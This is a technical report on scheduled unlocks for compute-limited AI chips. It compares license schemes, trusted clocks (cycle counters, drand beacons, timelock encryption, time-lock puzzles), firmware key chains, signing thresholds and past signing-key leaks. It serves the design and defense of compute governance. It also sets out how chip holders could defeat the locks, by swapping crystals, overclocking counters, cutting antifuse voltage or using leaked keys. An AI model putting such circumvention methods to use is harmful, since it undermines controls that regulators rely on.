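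Anyone who can sign firmware can replace a table stored in it, but nobody can alter a table in fixed hardware, even to correct a mistake. Petrie and Aarne discuss this trade-off for a guaranteed minimum level of performance that no update could revoke. Nobody could patch a security flaw in this guarantee without the users' cooperation. Choosing the level is also difficult, because a high minimum leaves little room for governance and a low one is worth little to the user. An issuer that fixed a schedule in hardware would have to make this choice for every step, up to three years ahead.

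Hardware also takes longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that making such changes to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. An agreement covering a single chip model might need less time, but the two sides would still have to settle the dates, or at least how to set them, before production.

The closest published idea to a scheduled unlock is the "ratchet" in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to create one is to make updates voluntary, because users would then install only those that gave them more options. The paper's example is a major AI incident that convinces governments the risks are real but leaves them very unsure how large they are. New chips might then start with a ban on all workloads above a moderate size, and the approvers would gradually add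 exceptions for particular kinds of work.

A ratchet stops anyone from tightening the rules, but each loosening still needs a new signed update. The approvers have no deadline for signing it, so they can stall, as the issuer can in the first construction. A table of dates would prevent this. The paper's two main reservations would also apply to a dated ratchet: nobody could force users to install security fixes, and more efficient algorithms might eventually make work below the original limit dangerous.

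### Stockpiles and fresh nonces

The second construction depends on stockpiling licenses, which Petrie treats as an attack. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock to the chip so that unused licenses expire. An export regulator worries that stockpiling could let chips keep running after it has decided to stop them, but the holder in a scheduled unlock needs that ability.

The issuer might still want to stop the holder from saving unused work for the next quarter, since saved work would allow the bursts of full-speed running described above. A license with both an earliest and a latest date would prevent this while leaving the stock of future licenses intact. However, a holder whose data center lost power for a whole quarter would permanently lose that quarter's work.

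Petrie's security blocks are harder to reconcile with a fixed schedule, because the random nonces in his main design make it impossible to sign licenses in advance. Two of his alternative designs, one with secret keys and one without cryptography, have the same problem because they also start from random numbers.

The exception is Petrie's counter-based block, whose nonces are predictable. The nonces for block 417 would be 417-0, 417-1, 417-2 and so on, so the issuer could sign the block's first 20 licenses on the day of delivery. With 1,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips, that would be 200 million licenses, or about 20 gigabytes at an assumed 100 bytes each. Petrie proposed this block because random number generators are difficult to verify. The idea of using it to sign licenses years ahead is this report's inference, and it has several problems.

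The most basic problem is that the licenses limit how much work the chips do but not when they do it, so the holder could load all 20 licenses one after another on the first day. The example schedule allows 35,000 chip-years of work over five years, so all 10,000 chips could run at full speed for the first three and a half years. To prevent this, the blocks would also have to check the date, but each is a tiny circuit with no clock. If they all relied on one shared clock, an attacker could target that clock instead of the blocks, and the protection that comes from having thousands of independent locks would largely disappear.

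Mixing several types of block on each chip, as Petrie recommends, would also make a scheduled unlock harder. If any essential block used random nonces, the holder would need the issuer's help every time the chip powered on. The chip would therefore have to use only counter-based blocks and give up much of that variety.

The counter also has a physical weakness. The block records a used license by writing to an antifuse, which requires a high voltage from a source outside the block. Petrie warns that an attacker might disable this source. The count would then stay the same and the old license would keep working, unless the block confirmed that the write had succeeded before adding the allowance.

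The counter-based block lets the issuer sign licenses in advance, but it doesn't provide a schedule by itself. Petrie's earlier firmware design seems a better starting point. It uses license IDs that must increase instead of nonces, so the issuer can number and sign 20 licenses at once. Its single license check is a weakness against attackers, but it gives the chipmaker an obvious place to add a date check.

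### Fuses and power cuts

At one fuse per license, quarterly licenses over five years require 20 fuses. They would probably fit on an existing chip if Petrie's guess of tens or hundreds of spare bits is right, and would easily fit in the 2,000 bits of a counter-based block.

Power cuts are a bigger problem than the number of fuses. Under ordinary licensing, a holder that loses the rest of a license in a power cut can request another. With licenses signed in advance, the holder has to wait until the next one becomes valid, which could be almost three months away.

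Suppose each chip restarts at random about once a month, and the holder runs it at full speed from the start of each quarter to use as much of the license as possible. With a cap of 25%, a license lasts 23 days, and the chip completes about 70% of the permitted work on average. With a cap of 100%, using the whole license takes a full quarter without a restart, and the chip completes only 32% of the permitted work on average. As the cap quadruples, average use would less than double, from 18% of the chip's capacity in the first year to 26%, 30% and finally 32%.

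Smaller licenses would reduce the loss at the cost of more fuses. The table gives the average loss at the 100% cap, again with about one restart a month:

| License period | Fuses over five years | Permitted work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 20 | 68% |
| Month | 60 | 37% |
| Week | 261 | 11% |
| Day | 1,826 | 2% |

Weekly licenses might not fit in an existing chip's spare fuses, and daily ones almost certainly wouldn't. Daily licenses would fit in the security blocks, but there would be about 18 billion licenses, totaling about 1.8 terabytes.

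The chip could also save its remaining allowance. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that copies its value to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. A restart would then lose at most about an hour of work, and 20 fuses would be plenty. Like the record of used licenses, the memory would have to be protected from the owner.

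For a scheduled unlock, a license could also raise the chip's speed cap permanently instead of granting an amount of work, though this would make little sense for an off-switch. The chip would run at 25% speed with no license, and each of the three later steps would burn one fuse. When the chip powered on, it would count the burned fuses and set its speed accordingly. A power cut wouldn't lower the cap, and the holder would need only three licenses per chip. But the issuer would lose the main benefit of ordinary licensing, since a stolen or smuggled chip would keep working at whatever level it had reached.

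### Comparing the constructions

The table assumes quarterly work budgets for the two constructions that use licenses. It treats firmware and fixed hardware separately because they differ in who can cancel the later steps.

| Construction | If the issuer is silent | Can anyone cancel later steps? | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger license signed at each date | Chips use up their current license and stop | Yes, the issuer can withhold the next license | Secure boot, a permanent device ID and a protected record of used licenses |
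| All licenses signed at the start | Cap rises on schedule until the licenses run out | Only through a firmware update | The same, plus a trusted clock, predictable license numbers and protected memory for unused allowance |
| Schedule in firmware | Cap rises on schedule | Only through a firmware update | Secure boot and a trusted clock |
| Schedule in fixed hardware | Cap rises on schedule | No, if firmware cannot override the circuit | A new chip design and a trusted clock |

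## How a chip can tell that a date has arrived

Any design in which the cap rises without the issuer's help needs a clock that both the issuer and the chip's holder trust. Petrie's 2024 license does not need one because it counts clock cycles, which a chip can do without outside information. A calendar date is harder to establish because the chip can only infer it from parts on its circuit board or from messages, and the holder controls both the board and every cable that leads to it.

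Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their guarantee processor. But nobody seems to have published a clock design for a scheduled unlock, so most of what follows is inference from tools built for other purposes, such as lotteries and sealed bids.

### Who gains from a wrong clock

The holder of an expiring license gains from a slow clock, and if the clock stops, the license never runs out. Designers of export controls therefore worry about owners who disconnect the battery, set the date back or send the chip an old time message.

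In a scheduled unlock, the holder gains if the clock runs fast, because the chip will run at 50% once its clock reads month 12, even if that month hasn't arrived. Anyone who wants to block the release gains if the clock stops. The holder can open the server and tamper with the parts, while an opponent abroad can mostly only withhold things, such as a message or a repair.

Because of this reversal, a clock that loses time whenever someone interferes with it protects the issuer quite well in a scheduled unlock, though it is useless for enforcing an expiry date. Old time messages also stop being a threat to the issuer, because they can only make the chip's clock read earlier than the true time.

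If a license had both a "not before" date and an expiry date, the clock would have to resist tampering in both directions, because the holder would want it to run fast until the license opened and slow afterwards. The clock is easier to build if the issuer can do without expiry dates.

### A clock with a battery

The obvious solution is a clock like the one that keeps time in a switched-off laptop. A quartz crystal vibrates at a known rate, a circuit counts the vibrations, and a small battery powers both. An ordinary crystal might be wrong by 20 parts per million, or about ten minutes a year. Over a three-year schedule, this accidental error would add up to about half an hour, which hardly matters.

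Someone could also deliberately make the clock run fast. If the crystal sits on the circuit board, a technician could replace it with one that vibrates twice as fast, and the chip would count 12 months after only six. Comparing several of the chip's clocks, as Petrie suggests, would reveal this only if the clocks were independent, and chips often derive several clocks from one external crystal. An oscillator made entirely of transistors on the chip would be independent, but its speed changes with temperature and voltage. Comparing the clock with this oscillator could probably reveal a doubled speed but not a 5% increase, which would bring the 36-month step forward by a little under two months.

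Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure with a battery that keeps its tamper sensors working when someone cuts the power. The same battery could run a clock inside the enclosure, so that anyone trying to reach the clock's crystal would set off the sensors. However, the enclosure is still a proposal for research, and Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

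An opponent abroad cannot easily stop 10,000 batteries, but some will fail anyway, and a chip whose battery fails will stay at its current cap until someone sends it the date. If only the issuer can do that, it can keep the chip at that cap by refusing. If 1% of batteries fail each year, the issuer would gain this power over about 100 chips a year.

### Time signed by the issuer

The issuer could instead send every chip the date. Each chip would send the issuer a nonce, as in Petrie's scheme for chips without secure memory, and the issuer would sign the nonce together with the current date to show that the reply was fresh.

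A scheduled unlock doesn't need the nonce. The chip only has to verify that month 12 has begun, and a message confirming this stays true however old it is. The issuer could therefore publish one short signed message, and the holder could copy it to all 10,000 chips. Each chip would burn a fuse to record that the month has begun.

A license issuer that also signs the date can decline to publish it. The signed date is then another license that the issuer must sign on the day, and it protects the holder no better than quarterly licensing. Signed time works better if the signer has no stake in the schedule, or if many other people would notice when it failed to publish the date.

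### Counting cycles

A chip's cycle counter can show that a minimum amount of time has passed. If a chip can't run faster than 2 GHz, it completes at most

2 × 10⁹ cycles per second × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles

in a year. A chip whose counter has reached 6.3 × 10¹⁶ is therefore at least a year old. The reverse doesn't hold, because a chip that spends a year in a box completes no cycles at all.

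Nobody outside the data center can withhold this evidence. The price is that the steps come late, even for a busy chip. The chips in the running example run at 1.7 GHz, so they take 14 months to count a year's worth of cycles at 2 GHz. If they are off for part of the time, they take longer:

| Share of time the chip is running | Month-12 step arrives | Month-24 step arrives | Month-36 step arrives |
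|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Month 14 | Month 28 | Month 42 |
| 80% | Month 18 | Month 35 | Month 53 |
| 50% | Month 28 | Month 56 | Month 85 |

The holder could leave idle chips switched on to collect cycles and pay for the electricity. But a replacement chip starts from zero however late in the schedule it arrives, and the holder would have no way to make up the missing cycles.

The lock can also slow the count. If the chip enforces the 25% cap by running its clock at a quarter of normal speed, it would need 4.7 years to count the first year's cycles. A work budget has the same effect if the counter stops whenever the budget runs out. To avoid this, the designers would have to count the cycles of a clock that keeps running at full speed while the cap limits the arithmetic.

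The holder could also speed up the count by cooling the chips heavily and overclocking them. At 2.5 GHz, a year's count takes 9.6 months. This attack is limited by the speed at which a chip's circuits fail, while swapping the crystal has no such limit. However, because a counter is a simple circuit, it might keep working at speeds where the rest of the chip makes errors. The issuer would therefore want to base its estimate of the limit on tests of real chips rather than on published specifications.

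The count also has to survive power cuts, so the chip could save it every hour in ordinary flash memory, along with a code computed from a secret key unique to that chip. The code would stop the owner from writing in a higher count or copying one from an older chip. The owner could still restore an old count, but that would only delay their next step, so the count doesn't need memory that the owner can't rewrite, as a record of unused allowance would. An owner who extracted the key from one chip could advance only that chip's count.

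### Randomness beacons as clocks

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals, for uses such as lotteries. drand is software that lets several parties run a beacon together, and a group called the League of Entropy runs its largest deployment. According to the League of Entropy (2020), the production network started on 10 August 2020, and the founding members include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile.

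Each drand round has a number that corresponds to a time. When that time comes, the members jointly sign the number. The signature serves as the random value because nobody can predict it without the private key. Each member holds only a share of that key, and a threshold number of members must combine their work to produce a signature. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes a network of 23 nodes with a threshold of 13, which published a value every 30 seconds and had never been down since its launch. A newer network, quicknet, has a round every three seconds. It began with 22 nodes run by 18 organizations, according to drand's *Timelock Encryption*.

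A chip that stores the beacon's public key can check the beacon's signature on a particular round as evidence that the date has arrived. At three seconds a round, month 12 falls about 10.5 million rounds after delivery. A pre-signed license could name that round in its "not before" field. The holder would download the beacon's signature on that round, or any later one, and copy it to the chip. The chip would not need a battery or a network connection.

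To unlock chips early, the holder would need the operators of 13 of the 23 nodes to cooperate. Those nodes could then sign every future round at once and unlock the whole schedule, perhaps without outsiders noticing. Someone trying to block the unlocks would need 11 nodes to stop signing, which would leave 12, one short of the number needed. The League spreads its nodes across four regions of the world and runs no more than 30% of them on any one cloud provider, so either attack would probably have to cross borders.

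If drand's members refused to release a round, that would also affect everyone else who uses the service, including Filecoin, a large data storage network that relies on drand to choose which participant adds the next block to its ledger. The members don't know who is waiting for which round and can't withhold one from a single customer. Stalling one holder through drand would therefore require shutting down a public service, whereas an issuer that signs its own time statements can stall one holder quietly.

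### Timelock encryption

Gailly and colleagues found a way to use the beacon's signatures as decryption keys. An issuer could encrypt the month-12 licenses to a future round and hand over the encrypted file on the first day. When the beacon signed that round, anyone with the file could decrypt it.

The mathematics uses points on elliptic curves. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but working backwards from the result to the number is impractical. It also uses a "pairing", a function e that takes two points and has the property that e(aG, bQ) = e(G, Q)ᵃᵇ. Leaving out some steps that protect against altered files, it works like this:

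1. The members create a secret number s, of which each has only a share. They publish P = sG, where G is a fixed public point.
2. The issuer converts the round number ρ into a point H(ρ), picks a secret number r and computes e(P, H(ρ))ʳ. It uses the result to scramble the key to the licenses, and gives the holder the scrambled key with the point U = rG.
3. When the date comes, the members publish their signature, π = sH(ρ).
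4. The holder computes e(U, π) and unscrambles the key.

The issuer and the holder get the same value because both expressions equal e(G, H(ρ)) raised to the power rs. Until the beacon signs, the holder knows neither r nor s and can't compute that value.

The beacon's members do the same work no matter how many files people encrypt. The issuer can lock every license for a given step with the same key, so one scrambled key per step would be enough for all 10,000 chips. In tests by Gailly and colleagues, an ordinary desktop processor decrypted about 1,000 such keys a second.

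Timelock encryption also works with Petrie's license as it stands. The chip doesn't need a date field or the beacon's public key, because the holder can't read the license until the date arrives. But the holder also can't check the license before then, so if the issuer supplied a meaningless file, the holder would find out only in month 12, after keeping its side of the agreement for a year. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, noticed this problem in an earlier scheme of their own, and thought that proving something about a hidden message was possible in principle but difficult.

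A readable license that names a round avoids this, because the holder can check the issuer's signature on the first day. It requires new firmware, but a chip with a scheduled lock needs that anyway, so the readable license seems better for most purposes.

### What happens if the beacon closes

drand's documentation warns that if the League shuts down, its members will delete their key shares. Nobody could then open files encrypted to later rounds, short of breaking the encryption with a quantum computer. A readable license would fare no better, since the chip would wait for a signature that never came.

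The League has already closed one network, for a rather minor reason. On 1 March 2023 it launched fastnet, its first main network to support timelock encryption. A few months later, someone checking the signatures with different software found that they didn't follow a technical standard. Romailler (2023) explains in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`* that this was not a security flaw, but it would have made the network harder for other software to use. Keeping fastnet alongside a corrected network would have raised the load on the nodes by 90%.

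The members voted to stop fastnet in December 2023 and delete their shares. Until then they would run it with 14 nodes and a threshold of 8, down from 21 nodes and a threshold of 11. They couldn't warn all the users directly because they didn't know who the users were. drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

Suppose an issuer had delivered the 10,000 chips on fastnet's launch day and tied all three steps to fastnet's rounds. Under the plan announced in 2023, none of the steps would have opened. With the later deadline, the month-12 step would have opened in March 2024, and the chips would then have stayed at 50% permanently. Romailler advised users to encrypt their files again for the new network. In a scheduled unlock, this would require the issuer's help, and the issuer might by then regret the schedule.

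The beacon's backers can change too. Protocol Labs, which looked after drand for the League, moved the team into a separate company called Randamu after four years, according to drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*. Members can join or leave without changing the network's public key, so a reorganization needn't interrupt the rounds. But the move suggests that three years is a long time to rely on a free public service with no duty to the holder.

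The two sides could avoid this by setting up their own beacon, whose members promise to keep signing until the last step. In 1996, Rivest and colleagues proposed a simpler version, in which trusted agents publish a public key for each future date and release the matching private key when the date comes. They calculated that one key for each day of the next 50 years would take up 3.6 megabytes, and the running example needs only three dates. But a private arrangement has no outside users, so stopping it would inconvenience only the holder.

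A chip might also use the growth of a public blockchain as a clock. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a blockchain for a related purpose, to show that a piece of data is some months old. However, the chip would receive only the blocks that its holder chose to give it. It would also have to check how much computing work had gone into them, because otherwise the holder could make up a chain.

Quantum computers are a further risk to a long schedule. Someone with a powerful enough one could work out the beacon's secret from its public key and open every step early. Petrie and Aarne want quantum-resistant signatures for updates to their guarantee processor, but according to drand's documentation, no quantum-resistant scheme is in wide use for the type of encryption drand uses.

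### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle needs no agent. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted a calculation that takes a known amount of time and can't be sped up by using more computers, so they chose squaring a number over and over.

The issuer multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n. It chooses a starting number a and a number of squarings t = TS, where T is the desired delay in seconds and S is the number of squarings the solver can do each second. The key to the license is hidden behind

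b = a^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The holder starts with a, squares it, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so 10,000 chips are no faster than one.

The issuer has a shortcut because it knows the primes. It computes φ = (p − 1)(q − 1), reduces the exponent to e = 2^t mod φ, and gets b = a^e mod n almost immediately. For example, with p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10, n is 77 and φ is 60. The solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The issuer finds that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets 2⁴ = 16 in one step. For primes hundreds of digits long, finding the shortcut without knowing p and q would take far longer than doing the squarings.

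Once the holder has the puzzle, the issuer can't withhold anything. But somebody has to keep a computer running for the whole period, and the delay depends on how fast that computer is. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles worked best for delays under about a month, and recommended trusted agents where precise timing mattered.

Rivest nevertheless set a much longer puzzle in April 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary. The puzzle, known as LCS35, held the key to a time capsule and was meant to last about 35 years. Rivest's talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* explains how he chose its length. He estimated that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second, and he assumed that computers would become 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. This came to about 80 trillion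 squarings.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019, after 3 years and 3 months of computing on an ordinary processor. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that a second team, using an FPGA, finished on 10 May after only two months.

Rivest said that the estimate was "within a factor of two", which is fair if one compares 20 years with 35. But Fabrot had started only in about 2016, and the estimate of computing speed was much further off. Rivest's assumptions imply that a computer in 2019 would do about 66,000 squarings a second, whereas Fabrot averaged about 780,000 and the FPGA team about 15 million. On the same assumptions, someone starting in 2019 should have needed around 18 years, roughly a hundred times as long as the FPGA team took.

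The difference in speed between the two solvers is just as much of a problem for a scheduled unlock. Rivest and colleagues had argued that intelligence agencies' fastest hardware would be only a small multiple faster than what consumers could buy. The FPGA was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor. If an issuer set a 12-month puzzle for a processor like Fabrot's, a holder with that FPGA would open it in 19 days, while a 12-month puzzle set for the FPGA would take an ordinary processor almost 20 years.

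A shorter forecast would have a smaller error, and the FPGA result gives designers a better idea of what special hardware can do. Even so, the issuer would have to guess how much a state would spend on a faster squaring machine to gain full use of 10,000 AI chips. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* offers a replacement puzzle that should last at least 15 years, until 2034.

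### Clocks for a three-year schedule

For steps one to three years away, a beacon signature with a cycle counter as a fallback looks like the best option. The chip would raise its cap when it received the beacon's signature for the agreed round or when its counter reached the threshold for that step, whichever came first. While the beacon works, each step takes effect on its scheduled date, even if the chips have been idle. If the beacon shuts down, the chips still unlock, but later.

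The loss from a closure would be tolerable for a busy data center. If the beacon disappeared on the first day and the chips ran continuously at 1.7 GHz, the holder would get about 13,700 chip-years over three years instead of 15,000, a loss of 9%, compared with a third if every step came a year late. A holder that often switched its chips off would lose more than 9%.

If the issuer worries more about the beacon's members opening the schedule early, it could require each chip to count a minimum number of cycles before accepting the beacon's signature. With the minimum for month 12 set at a quarter of a year's cycles, a chip at 1.7 GHz couldn't take the month 12 step until it had run for about three and a half months, even if every member of the beacon was corrupt. A chip in use only 30% of the time would still qualify by month 12. A higher minimum would protect the issuer better but would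 start to delay honest holders.

Time signed by the issuer could be a third way to open a step. It would be useful for replacement chips, whose counters start from zero, and it wouldn't delay other chips, which could still use the existing routes. For chips that are often switched off, a battery clock would be a better fallback than the counter, but only once someone has built an enclosure that keeps the holder away from the crystal. Time-lock puzzles are too unpredictable to include, even as a backup. Any one route is enough to raise the cap, so a holder who solved a puzzle years early could raise it whatever the other clocks showed.

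## Whose cryptographic keys the chip obeys

A good clock doesn't help the holder if someone else can replace the firmware that reads it. Anyone with the private key that signs that firmware can give the chip a different rule.

### From the root key to the license

Ordinary PCs check their firmware through a chain of signatures. In Intel's version, Boot Guard, the chain starts from a hash (a short string that serves as a fingerprint of a longer file) of the device maker's root public key. This hash is stored permanently in the chip, according to *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)*, by the firmware security company Binarly. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes what happens when the PC starts. A module signed by Intel runs first. The PC then uses a "key manifest" to check a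 "boot policy manifest", which it uses to check the first block of firmware.

Petrie's 2024 design would add a license to the end of a chain like this. Three private keys then matter:

| Private key | Who has it | What its signature proves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Chipmaker | That the chip may run this firmware |
| License key | Issuer | That the firmware may accept this license |
| Device key | The chip itself | That an attestation comes from this particular chip |

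The root key determines which license key the chip accepts, because in Petrie's design the license issuer's public key is part of the firmware file that the chipmaker signs. The signature stops the chip's owner from substituting another key, but the chipmaker can put a new issuer's key in the next version and sign that. Petrie doesn't state this, but it follows from his placing the key in the firmware.

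Suppose the holder in the running example already has all 200,000 of its licenses, and in month 10 its chips install a firmware update that contains a different key for verifying licenses. All of their signatures now fail, and rollback protection stops the holder from reinstalling the old version. The chipmaker could just as easily insert its own key and sign full-capacity licenses the same day.

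Petrie wanted to keep chipmakers out of licensing decisions because they might approve customers just to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. They would only pass on the regulator's licenses, which would prevent them from approving any by accident but not on purpose. It also wouldn't stop a government that can give the chipmaker orders, or an employee who secretly puts altered firmware into a release, which Petrie lists as a threat.

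The chipmaker also keeps a list of every chip's public device key, and without this list nobody can tell a genuine chip's attestation from a fake one. Both sides would want a copy of the entries for the 10,000 chips at delivery, so that a later dispute wouldn't depend on the chipmaker's records.

### Where the license key can go

In the simplest arrangement, the chipmaker signs both the firmware and the licenses with its own key, so the chip's holder only has to worry about that company and whichever government has power over it.

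Putting a regulator's key inside the chipmaker's firmware, as Petrie does, can make things worse for the holder by adding a second party that can block the schedule, even though it looks like a check on the chipmaker. If the issuer must sign a license at each date, the regulator can stall a step by not signing, and the chipmaker can still stall it with a firmware update.

The remaining option is to build the license keys into the circuit. Petrie's 2025 design, which spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, stores the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the pattern the foundry prints. He prefers this to writing the key into antifuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. He leaves room for more than one key but discusses several signers only as a defense against theft and as future work. A version with five states'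 keys in the circuit would therefore extend his design.

| Arrangement | Who can unlock the chips early | Who can stall a step | Can anyone replace a stolen license key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's key alone | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | Yes, with new firmware |
| Issuer's key in the chipmaker's firmware | Issuer or chipmaker | Issuer or chipmaker | Yes, with new firmware |
| Several parties' keys in the circuit | Enough of the parties acting together | Enough of the parties, and possibly the chipmaker | No |

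(The table assumes that someone signs a license at each date, that the chip doesn't check the date for itself, and that the holder can't refuse firmware updates.)

The chipmaker still appears in the last row because of how licenses reach the locks. Petrie's blocks treat everything outside them as untrusted, so firmware can't forge a license. But the licenses have to travel across the chip to reach the blocks, and he suggests that a small on-chip processor, like those Nvidia already includes, could manage this. If the chipmaker signs that processor's firmware, an update could discard the licenses on the way, and the chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Hardwired keys therefore protect the issuer from an early unlock much better than they protect the holder from a stall. To protect the holder as well, the designers would have to hardwire the delivery route too.

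Multi-party signing would do more to constrain the key holder at the top of the chain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic scheme in which all the approvers must sign each firmware update. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device, so the chipmaker could write new firmware but couldn't install it without their signatures. The chipmaker could then change a schedule in that firmware only if all the approvers agreed, provided that no other processor on the chip could override the guarantee processor.

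### How many parties can release or block

Suppose n parties each have a key, and the chip requires signatures from any k of them. Any k parties can then issue a license. The smallest group that can block one has n − k + 1 parties, because their refusal leaves only k − 1 to sign.

With five parties and a threshold of three, any three can issue and any three can block. Petrie suggests requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign each license. With six regulators, that means four can issue and three can block. (*International Security Applications* puts the number of votes a state needs to block new rules at n − k, which is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of three, a state with two votes leaves three for everyone else, and three is enough.)

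Petrie and Aarne provide sample code for counting signatures on firmware updates. The program computes a hash of the update and checks the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who isn't on the authorized list and any signer it has already counted, so that one party can't supply several of the signatures. It accepts the update once it has found the required number of valid signatures, k.

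The chip could instead check one joint signature, as drand's users do. This would suit a hardwired key, because the public key on the chip would stay the same when the membership changed. However, if k former members had kept their old shares, they could still sign together.

The choice of k involves a trade-off between a step that someone blocks and a step that comes early. To illustrate, suppose that each of five parties has a 10% chance of refusing to sign when a step is due, and a separate 10% chance of being willing to sign before it is due. If they all decide independently, the risks are:

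| Signatures required | Parties needed to block | Chance that refusals block a step | Chance that enough parties would sign early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

Real states don't decide independently. If three of the five belong to one alliance and vote together, a threshold of three gives that alliance complete control, and the 0.9% figures no longer apply. The choice of parties probably matters more than the threshold.

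A schedule can avoid some of this trade-off by requiring fewer signatures to release a step than to cancel it. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of firmware update, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. For a scheduled unlock, any one of the five signatures might be enough to release a step, while cancelling it would take all five. Everyone approved the release when they signed the agreement, so a signature in month 12 only carries out that decision. Cancelling the release changes the agreement and should therefore require everyone's consent.

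*International Security Applications* suggests that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running, so disabling someone's chips would require all of those states to refuse. The paper proposes this as a protection against abuse of power. That protection also makes the arrangement well suited to a schedule for expanding permitted compute.

An easily met release threshold is safe for the issuer only if the chip also checks the date. A chip with a trusted clock would reject the month-12 license in month 3, no matter who had signed it. Without that clock, the issuer would face the 41% risk in the top row.

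It is less clear whether the holder should have one of the keys. If one signature can release a step, the holder could open each step itself on the due date, which gives it much the same protection as having all the licenses from the start. It could also veto any cancellation, and the issuer would object that this includes a cancellation made because the holder broke the agreement in, say, month 10. Lowering the cancellation threshold to four of five would let the other four keyholders cancel without the holder's signature, but the holder would need only one ally to stop them.

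The cancellation threshold also has to apply to any other action that would have the same effect. A chipmaker that can sign firmware alone can use an update to cancel the schedule, whatever the license rules require. Petrie and Aarne would allow updates that change who signs future updates and how many signatures those updates need, so such an update should be at least as hard to approve as a cancellation.

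### What happened when signing keys leaked

Requiring k signatures also means that a thief has to steal k keys. Several leaks since 2022 suggest that this is worth the trouble.

In 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ released about 20 gigabytes of data stolen from Nvidia, including two certificates the company had used to sign drivers and programs. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Within days, security researchers found malware signed with the certificates, as ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports. Signing Windows software is separate from signing the firmware inside a GPU, so the theft probably wouldn't have helped anyone unlock a chip. But it shows that an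 expiry date on a key gives little protection if the machine checking the signature doesn't enforce it.

The 2023 attack on MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, was more damaging because some of the stolen keys belonged to a chain fixed in hardware. The attackers demanded $4 million and then began to publish the 1.5 terabytes of data they held, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. Matrosov and Pagani list four Boot Guard private keys, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. One more key affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

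MSI couldn't simply issue new Boot Guard keys, because the hash that each device checks them against is permanent. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked keys in firmware released in 2025. Anyone with such a key can sign firmware that the affected devices will accept for as long as those devices remain in use.

In the PKfail case of 2024, some device makers had shipped products with test keys from their firmware suppliers, several of them labeled "DO NOT TRUST". These served as the platform key, the master key for Secure Boot, which decides what a PC may load as it starts. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that each device maker should have generated this key in secure hardware. The private half of one test key was public on the code-sharing site GitHub from January to June 2023.

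Matrosov and Pagani found test or other non-production keys in 10% of 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years. TechSpot reports that such keys were also in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines. The recovery went much better than MSI's because owners can replace a platform key. Manufacturers issued new firmware, Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the keys, and by October 2025 the researchers had found almost no affected firmware among that year's releases.

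Similar failures keep occurring. A leak of Lenovo-related firmware code in 2022 contained five Boot Guard keys and affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In early 2025, two more Boot Guard keys turned up in an update package for Clevo laptops, and Matrosov and Pagani traced them to 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. They also report that Google's security team found AMD had protected updates to its processors' internal code with the example key from a public US standards document, and had used it for several generations of chips. Google's researchers could forge updates that the processors accepted.

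These cases don't show how often a carefully guarded key leaks, because most come from consumer hardware, where many companies share code and keys, and some of the keys were stored unencrypted in ordinary files. A government that signs AI chip licenses a few times a year should be able to protect its keys better. The difference between MSI and PKfail is a more useful lesson, because it counts against hardwiring license keys, which can't be replaced after a theft.

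When a PC firmware key leaks, PC owners are the victims, so they have good reason to install the fix. The holder of 10,000 locked chips would instead benefit from a leaked license key, which could unlock all of them to 100% on the first day if the chips didn't check the date separately. The holder would have no reason to install firmware that removed the key, so the issuer would need some way to compel the update or accept the loss.

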